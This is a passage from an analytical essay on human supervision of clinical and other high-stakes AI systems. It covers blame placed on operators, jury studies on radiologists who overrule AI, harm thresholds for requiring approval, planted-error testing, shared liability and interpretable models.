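Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator similarly protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had helped to create the situation.

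There is some evidence that people assign blame in this way. Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (cited in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

The best reply to Green is that supervisors do stop some dangerous outputs. Doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped most extreme doses, and staff at the Allegheny hotline investigated many reports that the faulty scores had ranked too low. A hospital or agency that removed these people and kept the AI would lose that protection. The results also show that Green's first premise is too sweeping, at least when errors are blatant or supervisors have evidence of their own.

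But Green's main objection is to treating a supervisor as a reason to adopt a bad system, and this objection can be right even when the supervisor prevents a lot of harm. In the first section's worked example, the AI alone did 500 units of harm, the supervised AI did 238, and doctors without AI did 200. If the hospital keeps using the AI, removing the supervisor would more than double the harm. But if the hospital bought the system only because a rule treated supervision as sufficient protection, the rule raised the harm from 200 to 238.

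### What happens to doctors who overrule an AI?

Doctors who wrongly overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, which AuntMinnie describes in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* In the study, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and what jurors learned about its error rate.

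Jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI's correct finding than when both had missed it. For a brain bleed, the shares were 72.9% and 50.0%, and for lung cancer they were 78.7% and 63.5%. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports these figures.

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong largely removed the penalty for disagreeing with it. When they learned that half of its alerts were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

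The radiologist was wrong in every version of the study. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm usually has no injured patient to face in court, but can't be sure at the time that the alarm is false. A doctor who thought only about personal costs would dismiss an alert if

*p·q·D* < *k*

where *p* is the probability that the alert is right, *q* is the probability of losing the lawsuit that follows if it is, *D* is the cost to the doctor of losing, and *k* is the burden of following the alert. The doctor would therefore dismiss alerts with *p* below *k*/(*qD*). If disclosing the error rate lowered *q* from 72.9% to 48.8%, that limit would rise by about half. A doctor who had previously dismissed only alerts with less than a 2% chance of being right would now dismiss those with less than a 3% chance. The model assumes that every missed disease leads to a lawsuit. If only some do,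 the limit is higher but still rises by half.

Fear of lawsuits should therefore make doctors accept more alerts, right or wrong. This lowers the false override rate, but it also lowers the catch rate for false alarms and leads to unnecessary scans, which Bernstein calls "defensive medicine". Fear of lawsuits gives doctors less reason to accept an AI's all-clear, because they can order another test at little legal risk and could still lose in court if they and the AI both miss a disease.

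The study did not measure doctors' decisions, so the size of any effect on override rates is unknown. Its participants also read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides.

Lawsuits could also encourage checks that don't catch errors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed. They sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read instead of a single one. A hospital that adopted double reading because of this result would gain legal protection, but would still need to find out whether it helped patients.

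### When should an AI act without approval?

Requiring a person to approve every output can make decisions worse if the AI is better at the task than the person. The review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Human-AI combinations tended to do better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The combinations did worse on decisions than on creating content. The 2026 update found a somewhat larger shortfall for generative AI.

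These averages don't settle the question for life-critical systems, because a supervisor who makes more mistakes overall can still reduce harm by stopping the worst ones. Rearranging the harm condition from the first section shows how high the AI's error rate *e* must be for supervision to reduce harm:

*e* > *fK* / (*cH* + *fK*)

In the worked example, the catch rate *c* is 60%, the false override rate *f* is 4%, and the harm of a missed error, *H*, is ten times that of a false override, *K*. The threshold is then an AI error rate of about 0.66%. Below that rate, requiring approval does more harm than good, even before counting the supervisor's time. If a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a false override, the threshold falls to about 0.07%.

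Showing that a system is below such a threshold takes many cases. If reviewers catch a share *c* of errors and find none in *n* cases, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/(*nc*). In the Utah prescription plan, if doctors caught 60% of errors and found none in the 250 advance reviews for a group of medicines, the error rate could be as high as 2%, three times the threshold in the example. If they also found none in the next 1,000 reviews, the upper limit would fall to 0.4%. The Utah system's real threshold may be quite different, and these limits hold only if later patients resemble those in the review.

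An AI that acts alone also needs limits on the damage it can do. For instance, a fixed software rule could block any vasopressor dose many times higher than the current one. Such a rule could stop many of the blatant errors that doctors are good at catching, so a supervisor would add less protection beyond the rule.

If no supervisor approves an AI's individual outputs, other people have to detect its failures. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Letting an AI act without approval removes much of the real-time oversight, so systemic oversight has to be stronger.

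The systemic layer works more slowly. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases a day and its error rate suddenly rises to 1%. Experts who fully check 20 random cases a day would need about 15 days to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error, and by then the AI would have made about 150. Checking 100 cases a day would shorten this to three days and about 30 errors. Even then, a single error would justify only a closer look, since good systems also make some. Random checks can therefore protect future patients from a failing system, but they come too late for many of the patients it harms first.

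Another reason to require human approval is that many people want someone to be answerable for a decision to kill, however accurate the machine is. But the experiments can show only whether that person catches errors.

### What can hospitals and developers do?

The most direct safeguard is to test the supervisor and the system together before use, with planted errors mixed into ordinary cases. The test should measure both the catch rate and the false override rate, and it has to be fairly large. The number of planted errors needed to estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *m* is about

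1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

Estimating a catch rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes 246 errors, or more if they are spread over only a few supervisors whose skills differ. If a hospital wanted the test to match a system that is wrong 5% of the time, it would need about 4,900 cases. A smaller test with more frequent errors would probably overstate the catch rate.

Hospitals could also plant errors during ordinary work. Airports do this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. The method gives supervisors practice and feedback on errors they would otherwise rarely see. But hospital software would have to withdraw every planted error that a supervisor missed before it could reach a patient, and if it failed, the patient could be harmed.

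Another option is for two people to check each output. Article 14 requires this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If either person can stop an output, their judgements are independent and each catches a share *c* of errors, together they catch 1 − (1 − *c*)². Two supervisors who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, but their false override rate would also rise, from 4% to nearly 8%. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. Each may also leave the work to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they found a risk of diffuse responsibility between its two designated overseers.

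Supervisors also need enough time and evidence to check the answer. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding people for accepting outputs quickly. A hospital should therefore include the time for proper checking when it estimates how much time an AI will save, because the system may save none if checking takes as long as doing the task without AI.

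Someone also needs the authority to act on patterns across cases. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist overrides a single wrong reading, a safety officer reviews the trend, a committee restricts the AI to certain patients, and a clinical lead suspends it if necessary. The researchers tried their template on four kinds of system, including automated insulin delivery, and found it useful for identifying gaps in oversight, but they did not test whether it reduced harm.

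Sharing legal responsibility would give the organisations that control these conditions a stronger reason to improve them. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants to divide duties among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November 2026 it also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

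The AMA has an obvious interest in this proposal, and complete protection would weaken doctors' incentive to check. But making doctors bear all the liability gives developers and hospitals too little reason to prevent errors that a careful doctor could not have found. A reasonable division of liability would hold doctors responsible for errors they had the time and evidence to catch, hospitals for staffing and monitoring, and developers for the system's accuracy and for disclosing its known weaknesses. Courts would still have to decide which errors a doctor could have caught, and tests with planted errors could help them decide.

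### Would a model that people can understand work better?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes when an understandable model would do. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) points out that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't easily tell which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can follow the model's own calculation.

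Rudin disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, at least for structured data such as ages, test results and counts of past events. One example predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

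A supervisor could check such a model against a person's file. If the model had counted four previous offences and the file listed one, the mistake would be obvious. These checks could be especially useful for catching faults in a tool's inputs, such as the false zeros at the Allegheny hotline.

Models like this are much harder to build for scans, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin describes image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples, but a doctor still has to judge whether the resemblance matters. No similarly readable model can replace a large language model that writes visit notes.

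Even a readable model may not help people catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked laypeople to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Doctors, who know their field, might do better, but a hospital would need to test them with planted errors to find out.
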